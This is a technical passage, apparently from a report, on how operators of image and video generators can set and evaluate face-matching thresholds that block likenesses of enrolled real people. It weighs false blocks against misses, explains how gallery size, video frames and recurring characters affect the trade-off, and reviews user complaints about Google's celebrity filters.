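The operator has to set a separate match threshold for each combination of matcher, gallery and generator. That requires measuring how high harmless faces score against the gallery, then deciding how many of them to block in order to catch real likenesses.

### From a tolerated error rate to a threshold

Suppose an operator protects 10,000 people and is willing to block one harmless face in a thousand. The procedure is:

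1. State the gallery size and the tolerated FPIR, here 10,000 people and 0.1%.
2. Divide the FPIR by the gallery size to find the FMR that the matcher needs, here one in 10 million.
3. Generate many faces that depict nobody in the gallery, using the kinds of prompts that users send. Search the gallery for each face, record the highest score, and set the threshold at the score that one search in a thousand reaches.
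4. Generate pictures that do depict enrolled people, using their names and photographs, and count how many score below the threshold. Their share is the FNIR.
5. If the filter misses too many, find a better matcher or tolerate a higher FPIR. Repeat the measurements whenever the gallery, generator or matcher changes.

The FMR from step 2 can rule out a matcher before anyone builds the filter. Step 3 measures the FPIR directly and doesn't rely on the binomial formula, so it also works when false matches cluster on a few faces, and for the algorithms that NIST says the formula does not apply to.

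*Contamination at the Operating Point* includes a calibration like the one in step 3. The researchers searched a gallery of about two million real people for 4,000 of its own members, hiding each person's own entry. The top score was below 0.396 in half of the searches and below 0.521 in 99.9% of them. A threshold of 0.521 would therefore give an FPIR of about 0.1%, but only about four searches scored above it, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03% to 0.26%. The median top scores with two other matchers were 0.305 and 0.325, so each would need its own threshold.

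### Which faces should the operator test?

A filter compares generated faces with photographs of real people, so its threshold should be tested on the same kind of comparison. Testing with real faces alone can give the wrong threshold. In *FaceKit*, thresholds that falsely matched 1% of real photographs flagged only 0.13% to 0.17% of generated faces. Calibrating on the photographs would have made the threshold stricter than necessary.

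Calibrating on faces from a different generator can be just as misleading. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, tested one collection of faces generated with a diffusion model and another generated with StyleGAN2. For an FMR of 0.001%, the diffusion collection needed a threshold of 0.630 and the StyleGAN2 collection needed 0.725. Applying the diffusion threshold to the StyleGAN2 faces produced an FMR of 0.132%, which is 132 times the target. The test used one small matcher and compared generated faces only with others from the same collection, so the size of the error may not carry over to a gallery of real people. The result is still a good reason to recalibrate after replacing the generator.

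The test faces must also be free of real depictions of enrolled people. Suppose an operator calibrates on a million faces from ordinary traffic, of which 1,000 depict an enrolled person. For an FPIR of 0.01%, the operator would set the threshold at the score that only 100 faces reach. Nearly all of those 100 would be real depictions, so the filter would miss about 900 of the 1,000.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* found a similar problem in a training collection that listed some people under two names. At an FMR of one in 10 million, these duplicates pushed the threshold up so far that the matcher missed 72% of true matches. After the researchers merged the duplicates, it missed 3.6%.

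To count chance matches, the operator can leave prompts with names or uploaded photographs out of the test, then inspect the highest-scoring matches that remain. This is better than deleting every high-scoring face, which would remove the chance matches too.

The right threshold also depends on the gallery. When Pangelinan and colleagues balanced the two error rates, the threshold rose from 0.455 with one photograph per person to 0.519 with four. Adding people who were not in the matcher's training data can have a larger effect. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, an FMR of one in a million required a threshold of 0.34 when most of the people were in the training data, but 0.53 after the researchers removed those people. A threshold set for a gallery of celebrities could therefore be much too low after the operator enrols private individuals.

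### How much testing does a very low error rate need?

According to a rule of thumb in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the number of comparisons needed to measure an error rate to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, is about 370 divided by the rate. For an FMR of one in a billion, that is about 370 billion comparisons.

Showing only that the rate is below one in a billion is easier. Three billion independent comparisons without a false match would be enough, because a matcher with exactly that rate would have only about a 5% chance of achieving that result.

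But comparisons that share a person are not independent, since false matches cluster on a few faces. *Contamination at the Operating Point* measured this effect in IJB-C, a benchmark of about 3,500 people. At an FMR of one in a million, its 15.6 million non-mated comparisons provided only as much information as about 2.7 million independent ones, so a measured rate of one in a million would rest on the equivalent of fewer than three independent false matches.

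The usual method treats all pairs as independent, which can make the threshold too loose. *Identities, Not Pairs* tested this method on pictures of objects such as birds, cars and products. The rate of false matches reached 2.87 times the target, and a safety margin that should have failed in 5% of trials failed in up to 55%.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) reviews ways to calculate the uncertainty in an error rate when comparisons are dependent and errors are rare. One way is to recalculate the error rate on many random samples of people instead of pairs, so that all of a person's comparisons enter or leave the sample together.

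The operator of a large generator can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring the FPIR instead of the FMR. Under Fallahi and colleagues' rule, measuring an FPIR of 0.1% to within 10% takes 370,000 searches, which is less than a day's output for a service that makes a million faces a day. The searches should come from many users and prompts, because many pictures of the same character provide little more information than one. The result applies only to the gallery that the operator searched.

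### What share of blocks is correct?

An FPIR of 0.1% sounds low, but real depictions of enrolled people may be just as rare. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share of blocked faces that really depict an enrolled person:

$$P(\text{depiction}\mid\text{block})=\frac{b\,(1-\text{FNIR})}{b\,(1-\text{FNIR})+(1-b)\,\text{FPIR}}$$

Here *b* is the base rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all faces that the filter blocks correctly, and the bottom is the share that it blocks, correctly or not.

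Suppose a service generates a million faces a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, depict one of 10,000 enrolled people. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of these, or 950. At an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is just under 1%, so the filter also blocks about 9,900 of the 999,000 harmless faces, and under 9% of its blocks are correct. At an FMR of one in 100 million, it blocks about 100 harmless faces. If it still catches 950 real depictions, about 90% of its blocks are correct.

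The second result is too optimistic, because a stricter threshold also makes the filter miss more enrolled people. *Contamination at the Operating Point* measured this increase for an ArcFace matcher, using web photographs of 150,000 people. With four randomly chosen photographs of each person, the matcher missed 18.5% of true matches at an FMR of one in a million and 45.4% at one in 100 million. With the first four listed for each person, which tended to be more alike, it missed 0.85% and 3.16% at the same two rates.

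The table applies these miss rates to the same million faces.

| FMR | False blocks per day | Missed, varied photographs | Correct share of blocks | Missed, similar photographs | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 9,900 | 185 | 8% | 9 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 277 | 42% | 17 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 454 | 85% | 32 | 91% |

The share of correct blocks is similar for both sets of photographs, but at the strictest threshold the filter misses 14 times as many real depictions in one set as in the other. An operator who tracks only the share of correct blocks might not notice that the filter is missing nearly half of the real depictions.

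Neither set of photographs shows how many generated likenesses a filter would miss. The best commercial algorithms miss far fewer people in NIST's mugshot searches, but a generator can draw Anna at an odd angle, in heavy make-up or as a much older woman. So the operator has to measure misses on generated pictures of enrolled people.

### Weighing false blocks against misses

The best balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each does. Let *p* be the probability that a particular face really depicts an enrolled person. Let *C*<sub>FB</sub> be the cost of a false block and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the face has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FB</sub>, and releasing it has an expected cost of *p C*<sub>M</sub>. Blocking is better when

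$$p\,C_M>(1-p)\,C_{FB},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C_{FB}}{C_{FB}+C_M}$$

If an operator considers releasing a real person's likeness in a sexual picture 1,000 times as bad as blocking an invented person's, the filter should block the picture when *p* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For an ordinary portrait, the operator might consider the two errors equally bad, and the filter should block it only when *p* is above 50%.

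The decision to block a face should depend on the probability that this particular face is a real depiction, not on the average for all blocked faces. A face that barely reaches the threshold is less likely to be a real depiction than one far above it. In the table's example with varied photographs, loosening the FMR from one in 10 million to one in a million catches 92 more real depictions a day and blocks about 8,900 more harmless faces, so about 1% of the additional blocks are correct. That is well above the 0.1% cutoff for the sexual picture, where the looser threshold is justified, but far below the 50% cutoff for the ordinary portrait.

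To turn the rule into a score threshold, the operator needs to know how common each score is among real depictions, *f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*), and among harmless faces, *f*<sub>0</sub>(*s*). By Bayes' rule, the filter should block a face whose highest score is *s* when

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}>\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{C_{FB}}{C_M}$$

With a base rate of 0.1%, and if a miss and a false match are equally bad, the score has to be at least 999 times as common among depictions of real people as among harmless faces. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false match, the score only has to be about equally common in both groups. The base rate may also differ between types of picture. If people who make sexual images more often try to depict someone real, that is another reason for a lower threshold for those images.

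How bad each kind of error is remains a matter of judgement. Pangelinan and colleagues leave the trade-off between the two to the operator, and set the thresholds in their own tests so that both error rates were equal. Equal rates would be a poor choice for a filter with a low base rate. If both were 1%, the service in the example would block 9,990 harmless faces a day and miss only 10 real depictions, which makes sense only if a miss is far worse than a false block. The harm from a false block can also vary, since losing one picture matters less than losing a character who appears throughout a comic.

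### Adjusting the score for each face

To allow for faces that resemble many others, an operator can normalize the score by subtracting how strongly each of the two faces resembles people in general. *Identities, Not Pairs* tested a method of this kind, which can be written as

$$s'(a,b)=2s(a,b)-r(a)-r(b)$$

Here *r* is a face's average similarity to the ten most similar faces in a separate reference set. Suppose a generated face has an *r* of 0.25 and scores 0.50 against both Anna and Bea. Anna looks like many people and has an *r* of 0.40, so her normalized score is 2 × 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.35. Bea has a more unusual face and an *r* of 0.20, so her normalized score is 0.55. The same resemblance counts for more with Bea because it is less likely to be a coincidence.

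In one test with pictures of products, this method raised the share of true matches accepted from 5.8% to 22% without loosening the limit on false matches. But it lowered that share in 24% of the combinations tested, and the study did not cover faces or gallery searches. An operator would need to test the method on the filter's own data.

Another option is to give each enrolled person their own threshold. In the example with 10,000 people and an FPIR of 0.1%, splitting the false matches equally would allow each person one per 10 million harmless faces. Under the rule of Fallahi and colleagues, measuring that rate accurately for one person would take 3.7 billion faces, or about ten years of output from the example service.

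The operator would have to estimate it from less data, as Günther and colleagues do with a curve-fitting method that uses several hundred of the closest photographs of other people. A simpler policy would be to raise the threshold only for the few enrolled people who cause the most false blocks. Under either policy, someone with many lookalikes would get weaker protection than someone with an unusual face.

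### Using a person's other photographs

When a gallery holds several photographs of each person, the filter can check whether all of a person's photographs resemble the generated face. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, rank every photograph by its similarity to the probe, which is the face being checked, and then look at where the top-ranked person's other photographs fall. If the top-ranked photograph is of Anna and the probe really shows her, her other photographs should rank close behind. If the probe shows a stranger who shares only the expression or lighting of that one photograph, Anna's other photographs should rank much lower.

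The researchers trained a small neural network to make this decision from the ranks of three other photographs, so their main experiment needed four photographs per person. The method can work with two, but accuracy improved up to four. To train and test the network, they searched for each person twice, once with that person's photographs in the gallery and once without.

With AdaFace and good photographs of African-American men, the rank method was right 97.7% of the time. A plain score threshold was right 71.4% of the time, but the researchers had set it very strictly, aiming for an FPIR of 1 in 10,000. Pangelinan and colleagues later used AdaFace on good photographs of men from the same collection, and a threshold that balanced the two errors was right 99.4% to 99.8% of the time. The rank method's large advantage over thresholding on good photographs therefore seems to come mostly from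 the choice of threshold.

Both studies also tested equal numbers of enrolled people and strangers, while nearly all the faces that a filter checks may be harmless. Suppose the rank method makes both kinds of error equally often, and the strict threshold really achieves its target FPIR. On the million faces from the example, the results would be:

| Method | Accuracy in the study | False blocks per day | Real depictions missed per day | Correct share of blocks |
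|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of other photographs | 97.7% | 22,600 | 23 | 4% |
| Strict score threshold | 71.4% | 100 | 573 | 81% |

The more accurate method in the study would block over 200 times as many harmless faces as the other. It would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 40 times as harmful as a false block. The operator could perhaps set the network to block fewer faces, but Bhatta and colleagues did not report its results at very low FPIRs.

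Ranks may be more useful for poor images. The method was still right 93.3% of the time after the researchers shrank the probes to 28 by 28 pixels. It might help with small faces in the background of a crowd, although they trained a separate network for each kind of damage.

### Asking several matchers

An operator with one photograph per person can instead check whether several matchers pick the same person. Pangelinan and colleagues found that requiring more matchers to agree reduced false matches. With good photographs, two matchers picked the same wrong person for 35% to 40% of strangers, while all ten did so for about 6% to 8%.

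Even at 6%, the example service would make about 60,000 false blocks a day. The fixed threshold was also more accurate overall on good photographs, at 99.4% to 99.8%, compared with about 96% to 97% for agreement among the ten.

Agreement among matchers might work better as a second check on faces that have already reached a score threshold. It would probably remove fewer than 94% of the false blocks, because a stranger who closely resembles Anna is more likely than most to fool every matcher. The ten matchers differed only in their random starting points, so networks with different designs and training data might disagree more often about strangers. The five networks in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* gave very different results for the same faces. Pangelinan and colleagues did not test a mixed group or combine agreement with a threshold.

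### What can the prompt add?

If a user asks for Anna by name, the filter can compare the picture with Anna alone instead of all 10,000 people. With only one comparison, it can use a much looser threshold without causing many false blocks.

Suppose half of all prompts that name a film star produce a recognizable likeness of her. If the filter catches 95% of likenesses and has a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, then by Bayes' rule a match has a 99.9% probability of being correct. For an obscure person whose name produces a likeness in only 1% of pictures, the probability is still about 91%.

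*NAMESAKES* provides evidence that fame makes such a difference. The researchers tried to tell real names from slightly altered, invented ones by examining the faces that four image models generated for them. Their method did little better than chance for the least famous tenth of the people. For the more famous half, it ranked a real name above an invented one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A picture is therefore much more likely to show the person named if that person is famous. The filter should also take uploaded photographs into account, because they can supply the likeness of an obscure person.

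Prompts without names or photographs need a stricter threshold. Suppose they produce 950,000 of the million faces in the example but only 100 of the 1,000 real depictions. At an FMR of one in a million, only 1% of blocks for these prompts would be correct. At one in 100 million, half would be correct, assuming the filter still caught 95% of depictions.

The filter still has to search the full gallery when a prompt names no one, because the generated face can resemble a real person anyway.

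### When should a person decide?

Human review could correct some false blocks, but it is slow and reviewers make mistakes. At an FMR of one in a million, the example service would block about 10,900 faces a day. If each took 30 seconds to check, checking them all would take about 90 hours of reviewers' time a day.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* gives some idea of how often a reviewer would confirm the matcher's results. One person checked 100 of the matches its search flagged between a benchmark and a training collection. In 42 cases, the stored picture had no usable face. The reviewer confirmed 40 of the other 58, or about 69% after adjusting for how the sample was chosen.

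The reviewer was not clearly more likely to confirm matches with higher scores, confirming 7 of 9 with scores between 0.60 and 0.65 and 7 of 9 with scores above 0.80. But none of the 4,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery had produced a score above 0.541. The highest-scoring matches are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and some of the reviewer's rejections may have been mistakes. The study had only one reviewer and too few cases to show how often that happened.

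An operator could have human reviewers check only the blocks that users appeal. Reviewers could look at the prompt and any uploaded photographs as well as the two faces, which would help them distinguish a chance resemblance from a requested one. However, appeals cannot catch matches that the filter missed, because it has already released those pictures.

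## How much harmless output does the filter cost?

Capability loss is the share of harmless requests that a filter stops the generator from fulfilling. It can differ from the FPIR, which is measured per face. The filter blocks a single portrait as often as one face falsely matches, and it doesn't block pictures without faces, such as landscapes. If 30% of harmless requests are for single portraits and the rest show no faces, an FPIR of 1% stops 0.3% of harmless requests at the first attempt. For other pictures, the loss also depends on how many faces they contain and whether the user will accept a different face.

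### Pictures with several faces

The filter blocks a picture if any face in it matches. For *k* unrelated faces,

$$\text{loss}=1-(1-\text{FPIR})^k$$

At an FPIR of 1%, the filter blocks a picture of five unrelated people 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of the time.

| Unrelated faces in the picture | Loss at FPIR 0.1% | Loss at FPIR 1% | Loss at FPIR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 41% |
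| 20 | 2.0% | 18% | 88% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.5% |

Generated crowds often have fewer distinct faces than this assumes. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that image models asked for a crowd consistently reuse the same face. Five copies of one face are little more likely to produce a false match than a single portrait, so the loss would be close to 1%. The researchers trained a generator to draw distinct people. A filter would probably block more of its crowds, because each new face is another chance to match.

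### When any face will do

A user who wants a lighthouse keeper for a brochure may not mind which face she has. If the filter blocks the first picture, the generator can draw another. The second attempt is necessary with probability FPIR, the third with probability FPIR², and so on, so the expected number of attempts is

$$1+\text{FPIR}+\text{FPIR}^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\text{FPIR}}$$

Getting one picture past the filter takes an average of 1.01 attempts at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. A service could redraw blocked pictures automatically, and the user would notice only a delay.

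The formula assumes that each attempt produces an unrelated face. But *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* also found that rewarding variety only within each picture led to duplicate faces across separate pictures. A second attempt may therefore produce the same face that the filter has just blocked. In the extreme case, one prompt in 100 always produces the same blocked face and the other 99 never produce a blocked face. The average FPIR is still 1%, but a user with that one prompt has to change the wording, because redrawing never helps.

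Unlimited attempts also help people who want a real likeness. If the filter misses 5% of pictures of Anna and the misses are independent, a user who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

### When the character has to stay the same

Now suppose the lighthouse keeper is the heroine of a comic with 40 panels. If each panel were an independent trial at an FPIR of 1%, a third of artists would have at least one panel blocked, and redrawing it would solve the problem. But the panels all show the same face, so a resemblance to Anna recurs from panel to panel. If it recurred in every panel, the filter would still block 1% of panels overall, but all the blocks would fall on one artist in 100, who couldn't use the heroine at all.

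Generators can closely reproduce a face from reference images. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) tested seven video models on 50 clips of people talking, giving each model three reference frames from outside the clip. Each model's average ArcFace similarity to the references was between 0.76 and 0.88, far above the thresholds matchers usually use to treat two faces as the same person.

The scores against Anna will still vary a little with pose and lighting. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the match threshold is 0.391.

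| Character's average score against Anna | Share of pictures blocked | Panels blocked out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1% | Usually none |
| 0.36 | 15% | About 6 |
| 0.42 | 83% | About 33 |

An artist whose character has an average similarity score of 0.36 can redraw the blocked panels, perhaps from a different angle. An artist whose character averages 0.42 almost has to change the character. A service could reduce this disruption by searching the gallery with several test pictures when a user first creates a character.

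### Why video frames are not independent trials

A ten-second video at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. At an FPIR of 1% per frame, the filter would block 91% of harmless videos showing one person if the frames' results were independent, and 1% if all the frames gave the same result. Neighbouring frames show the same face in nearly the same pose and light, so their results are unlikely to be independent.

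The real figure should lie between these extremes, since a turn of the head or a blurred frame can push the score over the threshold for a moment. An operator can measure the share of harmless clips that the filter blocks, *L*, and convert it into an equivalent number of unrelated faces:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\ln(1-L)}{\ln(1-\text{FPIR})}$$

If the filter blocks 3% of harmless clips at an FPIR of 1% per frame, a clip is about as likely to trigger a false match as a set of three unrelated faces, however many frames it has.

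Averaging a person's embeddings across frames would make the filter less sensitive to a single odd frame. *MBench* (2026), a test of how consistent generated videos are, takes 32 frames from a video, tracks each person through them and compares each of that person's embeddings with the average. A filter could search the gallery once with that average instead of 32 times with single frames.

Cuts between shots make the trials more independent. *PersonaShot* (2026) found that video models frequently change a character's identity at a cut. The models averaged 0.78 for visual quality within shots but 0.58 for visual consistency across them, although these scores also cover things like backgrounds. Some of the variation comes from the camera angle. Differences in pose, size and visibility can give the same character a low similarity score, so *MSBench* (2026) compares each face with the most similar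 one in the other shot.

At an FPIR of 1%, the filter would block 18% of 20-shot films if the model drew a new face in each shot, but only about 1% if the character's face stayed perfectly consistent. Video models that keep faces more consistent could therefore have fewer films blocked by false matches, but the films still blocked would be harder to fix by redrawing one shot.

### From a celebrity list to a whole population

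The loss also depends on how many people the filter protects. An FMR of 7.5 in 10 million, the rate calculated earlier for real strangers in the gallery of Ji and colleagues, gives an example. The filter blocks half of all harmless faces when

$$N=\frac{\ln 2}{\text{FMR}}\approx\frac{0.693}{7.5\times10^{-7}}\approx 920{,}000$$

The next table uses the same rate for four galleries, then shows the FMR the matcher would need to block only 1% of harmless portraits. The last column gives the misses that *Contamination at the Operating Point* measured at that FMR with a different ArcFace matcher. The lower figure is for similar photographs of each person, and the higher one is for varied photographs.

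| Gallery | Harmless portraits blocked at 7.5 in 10 million | FMR needed to block only 1% | True matches missed at that FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 celebrities | 0.75% | 1 in 1 million | 0.9% to 19% |
| 1 million users of a platform | 53% | 1 in 100 million | 3% to 45% |
| 100 million users of a platform | Nearly all | 1 in 10 billion | Not measured |
| 8 billion people | Nearly all | 1 in 800 billion | Not measured |

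A filter that protects only a list of celebrities blocks little harmless output, even without a stricter threshold. A filter can also protect a million users if the operator accepts that it will miss more faces that resemble them. For a large platform, the required false match rate is a hundred times lower than the lowest rate the study tested. The study's 150,000 people formed about 11 billion pairs, so a threshold for a false match rate of one in 10 billion would have been based on about one false match.

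At stricter thresholds, the filter would probably miss many true matches. With varied photographs, the matcher missed 6.6% of true matches at an FMR of one in 10,000. The next four tenfold reductions in the FMR raised the miss rate by 5, 7, 9 and 18 percentage points. *BioBind* (2026), which describes a system for detecting people who enrol twice, found a similar trade-off under milder conditions. When people changed their expression, turned their heads by up to 30 degrees or partly covered their faces, misses rose from 1.8% to 4.6% as the FMR fell from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

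Using current matchers to protect the whole population would have nearly the same effect as banning realistic faces. Letting the filter block half of harmless portraits instead of 1% would raise the acceptable false match rate only about seventyfold. To protect 8 billion people, the rate would still have to be about one in 12 billion.

However, the estimate that the filter would block half of harmless faces with a gallery of 920,000 people may be too pessimistic. *Contamination at the Operating Point* reports a calibration search of two million people, using a matcher of the same design and training data. At the estimate's FMR, about 79% of strangers in that search should have reached Ji and colleagues' threshold of 0.391. The median top score was 0.396, so only a little over half did. By this measurement, the filter would block half of harmless faces with a gallery of nearly two million,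 about twice the estimate. Clustered false matches or the use of single photographs instead of averages might explain the difference.

In the same search, only 5% of strangers scored above 0.451, so raising the threshold by 0.055 could cut the loss from half of all portraits to one in twenty. But even at 0.391, Ji and colleagues' matcher missed 5.7% of true matches on a benchmark, and a higher threshold can only increase that figure.

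For users who will accept any face, a convenient approximation is

$$\text{expected attempts}=\frac{1}{(1-\text{FMR})^N}\approx e^{N\times\text{FMR}}$$

Doubling the gallery squares the expected number of attempts needed to generate a portrait that passes the filter. At a false match rate of 7.5 in 10 million per comparison, a portrait takes about 2.1 attempts on average with a million people in the gallery, 4.5 with two million and 1,800 with ten million.

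As the gallery grows, group pictures become impractical sooner than pictures of one person. With a million people in the gallery, a picture of five unrelated faces would take about 43 attempts if the generator had to redraw every face each time. If it could redraw only the faces that matched, it would draw about 11 faces in total.

### The part of face space that each person excludes

Scaling every embedding to length 1 makes each face a point on the surface of a sphere. The points whose similarity to Anna's is at or above the threshold form a cap around hers, like the region around a pole on a globe. The filter blocks any generated face in this cap.

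At a threshold of 0.391, the cap around Anna extends 67 degrees from its centre. On a globe, such a cap would cover 30% of the surface. In the 269-dimensional model that Ji and colleagues use for faces, it covers 1.35 parts in 100 billion, because in so many dimensions nearly all points lie at close to a right angle from Anna. Raising the threshold from 0.319 to 0.448 shrinks the cap by a factor of more than 8 million in this model.

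The caps overlap, so adding up their sizes counts some faces more than once. A face exactly halfway between two enrolled people who score 0 against each other would score 0.71 against both and fall in both caps. If each cap contains an average of 7.5 in 10 million generated faces and the overlaps are random, the totals are:

| People in the gallery | Sum of the caps | Share of faces in at least one cap |
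|---|---|---|
| 360,000 | 27% | 24% |
| 920,000 | 69% | 50% |
| 4 million | 300% | 95% |

The last column uses the binomial formula again. Each new person excludes the same proportion of the faces still allowed, so each one excludes fewer faces than the person before. Enrolling Anna's sister would probably exclude fewer new faces than enrolling an unrelated woman, because the sister's cap would overlap more with Anna's.

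There may still be plenty of room between the caps. If faces were added to an empty sphere, each outside the caps of all the others, until no more would fit, the caps would cover the whole sphere, since any gap would have room for another face. With each cap covering 1.35 parts in 100 billion of the sphere, that would take at least 74 billion faces. *ArcFace* (2018), the paper that introduced the recognition network, made a related calculation for people spread evenly over the sphere. The average angle between nearest neighbours shrank only slowly as the number of people grew from 10,000 to 100 million.

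A filter that checks against a million real people can block half of a generator's ordinary faces, even though the generator can produce billions of distinct faces, because real and generated faces are not spread evenly across the range of possible faces. The filter could block fewer if the generator were designed to produce faces that fall in the gaps between real ones.

### Can a generator avoid enrolled faces?

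Ji and colleagues built such a system. It first chooses an embedding in a gap, then draws a face to match. To choose the embedding, it

1. starts from a real person's averaged embedding, *r*, and finds the ten most similar people in the gallery
2. computes a direction, *z*, that points away from those ten, with random variation mostly along the directions in which real faces vary
3. moves from *r* in that direction and rescales the result to length 1, giving *s* = (*r* + *αz*) / ‖*r* + *αz*‖
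4. compares *s* with every enrolled person and every embedding already chosen, and tries again if any score is too high.

The number *α* controls how far the new identity moves from the starting person. If *z* is at a right angle to *r*, the similarity between the new identity and the starting person is 1/√(1 + *α*²). An *α* of 2 gives 0.447, which would still match at the 0.391 threshold, while an *α* of 4 gives 0.243, which would not. The experiments followed this pattern. About 85% of the embeddings matched no one in the gallery when *α* was 2, and none of the ten million matched anyone when *α* was 4.

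Moving an embedding too far may make it too unusual for an image generator to draw a convincing face from it. Ji and colleagues therefore trained GapGen, a version of InstantID, an existing generator that draws portraits from ArcFace embeddings. Some training steps used real portraits, while others used embeddings from the gaps, for which no photograph exists. For these embeddings, GapGen drew a face, the matcher computed the face's embedding, and training adjusted GapGen to bring that embedding closer to the requested one.

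The researchers generated faces for a million of these identities, and 98.6% matched none of the 360,232 people in the gallery. An estimated 24% of real strangers would match someone in it. The other 1.4% of generated faces matched someone because they had drifted from their requested embeddings, none of which matched anyone. About 89% of the faces scored above 0.6 against the requested embedding, so they were usually close to it but not exact. A final check on each picture could catch the failures, and a user willing to accept any face would need about 1.014 attempts on average.

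### What happens when more people enrol?

A face that matches nobody in the gallery can still match someone added later. When Ji and colleagues enlarged the gallery by half, the share of drawn identities that matched nobody fell from 98.6% to 97.8%. About 8,200 previously clear identities would have needed replacing.

That implies an FMR of about 4.6 in 100 million between the drawn faces and the newcomers, a sixteenth of the rate for real strangers. Avoiding the original gallery therefore made matches with people outside it much less likely too, presumably because the faces were in sparsely populated regions. But the losses would accumulate as more people were added. At the same rate, ten million newcomers would match about 37% of the identities that had been clear.

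An operator could leave some margin by requiring new identities to score below 0.360 when the filter's threshold is 0.391. Ji and colleagues suggest monitoring identities whose scores later rise to between 0.360 and 0.391, and revoking those that reach 0.391. In their model, the stricter rule reduces the number of possible distinct faces from 74 billion to 1.8 billion. That is still ample for a million characters, although both figures are rough because the model assumes faces are evenly spread.

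Replacing a face may be acceptable for a new customer service robot, but replacing the face of a comic heroine whom readers have followed for years causes the same loss as a false block, only later. An operator could exempt existing characters from matches to newly enrolled people, but those people would have weaker protection.

### Where avoidance does not help

The method needs access to the whole gallery while it chooses faces. A company that runs both the generator and the filter has this access, but an outside developer whose pictures must pass someone else's filter may not. The guarantee for the chosen embeddings also applies to only one matcher. The chosen faces avoided matches fairly well with the two other matchers that Ji and colleagues tried, but a company would have to test this again after changing its matcher.

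Invented characters that don't resemble real people can still resemble one another, so two comic artists could receive heroines who look like the same woman. Among a million drawn identities, about 22% matched another one, up from 0.4% among 10,000. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of comparisons rather than to worse drawing.

A more serious limit is that GapGen draws a face for an embedding the system chooses, while most users start with a description. Text prompts can change the style and background of its pictures, but Ji and colleagues did not control the age, sex or ancestry of the identities. A user who wanted a lighthouse keeper in her fifties could reject candidates until one looked right. More exact requirements leave fewer suitable gaps, and some generators offer less variety for particular groups. Boddeti and colleagues, for example, estimated that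 two generators trained on celebrity photographs could produce fewer distinct people under 20 than people in older age groups.

Some harmless requests can't be met with a substitute face. A woman who resembles Anna and uploads her own photograph wants a picture of herself, and a family restoring a portrait of a grandmother who looked like a film star wants a picture of the grandmother. Redrawing the face or moving it into a gap would get the picture past the filter, but it would show somebody else.

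## What do filters in use show?

No major provider appears to publish how often its filter blocks a harmless picture because an invented face resembles a real person. Google, OpenAI, YouTube and ByteDance describe parts of their safeguards, but only YouTube clearly compares faces against a gallery of enrolled people, and it checks uploaded videos, not a generator's output.

| System | What it checks | Whom it protects | What follows a match | Published error rates |
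|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's image and video generators | Prompts, input images and outputs | Celebrities or "prominent" people, with no public list | Google blocks the request or the output | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures | Real people, under broader content policies | OpenAI withholds the picture | Unsafe pictures shown, on adversarial prompts only |
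| YouTube's likeness detection | Newly uploaded videos | Adults who enrol | The enrolled person reviews the video | None |
| Seedance 2.0 in ByteDance's CapCut | Uploaded images and videos | Anyone with a real face | CapCut refuses to make a video from the upload | None |

### Google's celebrity codes

When Google's image generator blocks a request, the developer may receive a code giving the reason. Google Cloud has two codes for celebrities, 29310472 for the prompt and 15236754 for the output image. A resemblance that nobody asked for could trigger the second. Google gives no error rate for the check and doesn't mention face matching.

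The codes are also imprecise. A third code, 64151117, covers both celebrities and children without distinguishing them. Google Cloud's documentation for Veo, Google's video generator, uses 15236754 in a sample message about an input image. That code could appear because a user uploaded a film star's photograph, in which case the block is correct, or because Google's software mistook an invented face for hers.

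A developer could still send thousands of prompts for invented people and count the celebrity codes to get a rough rate of first-attempt blocks for those prompts. But Google withholds the blocked pictures, so the developer couldn't check whether the faces looked like celebrities or whether the generator had copied them.

### Complaints about "prominent people"

In 2026, users of Flow, Google's tool for making videos, complained that it was treating invented characters as real people. *Critical Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, begins with a paying subscriber whose characters Flow kept rejecting under its policy on "prominent people", even after the subscriber renamed them and simplified the prompts. Another user had made more than 100 videos with one character before the problem began. A third had a character rejected less than 24 hours after creating it in Flow. Several users could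 no longer use avatars of themselves.

The first subscriber guessed that a face-matching threshold or text filter was too strict, but nobody from Google explains the errors in the thread. If Google does use a face matcher, a character that had worked for weeks could start failing every time if Google lowered the similarity needed for a match or added a real person who resembles the character to the matcher's database, because the character looks the same in every clip. An ordinary software fault could look the same to the user. One person found that videos still worked in the Gemini app while failing in Flow, so the two products may have used different checks.

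A complaint by kimo_sabe, in *Veo 3.1 blocking images of our own AI avatar*, is more specific because it includes the codes. The user's company had made an avatar with Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's image generators, and Veo blocked several pictures of it under the celebrity code, 15236754, and a code for children. The user says the avatar is clearly an adult and not a celebrity. If both codes were wrong, a chance match to a famous face would explain only the celebrity code.

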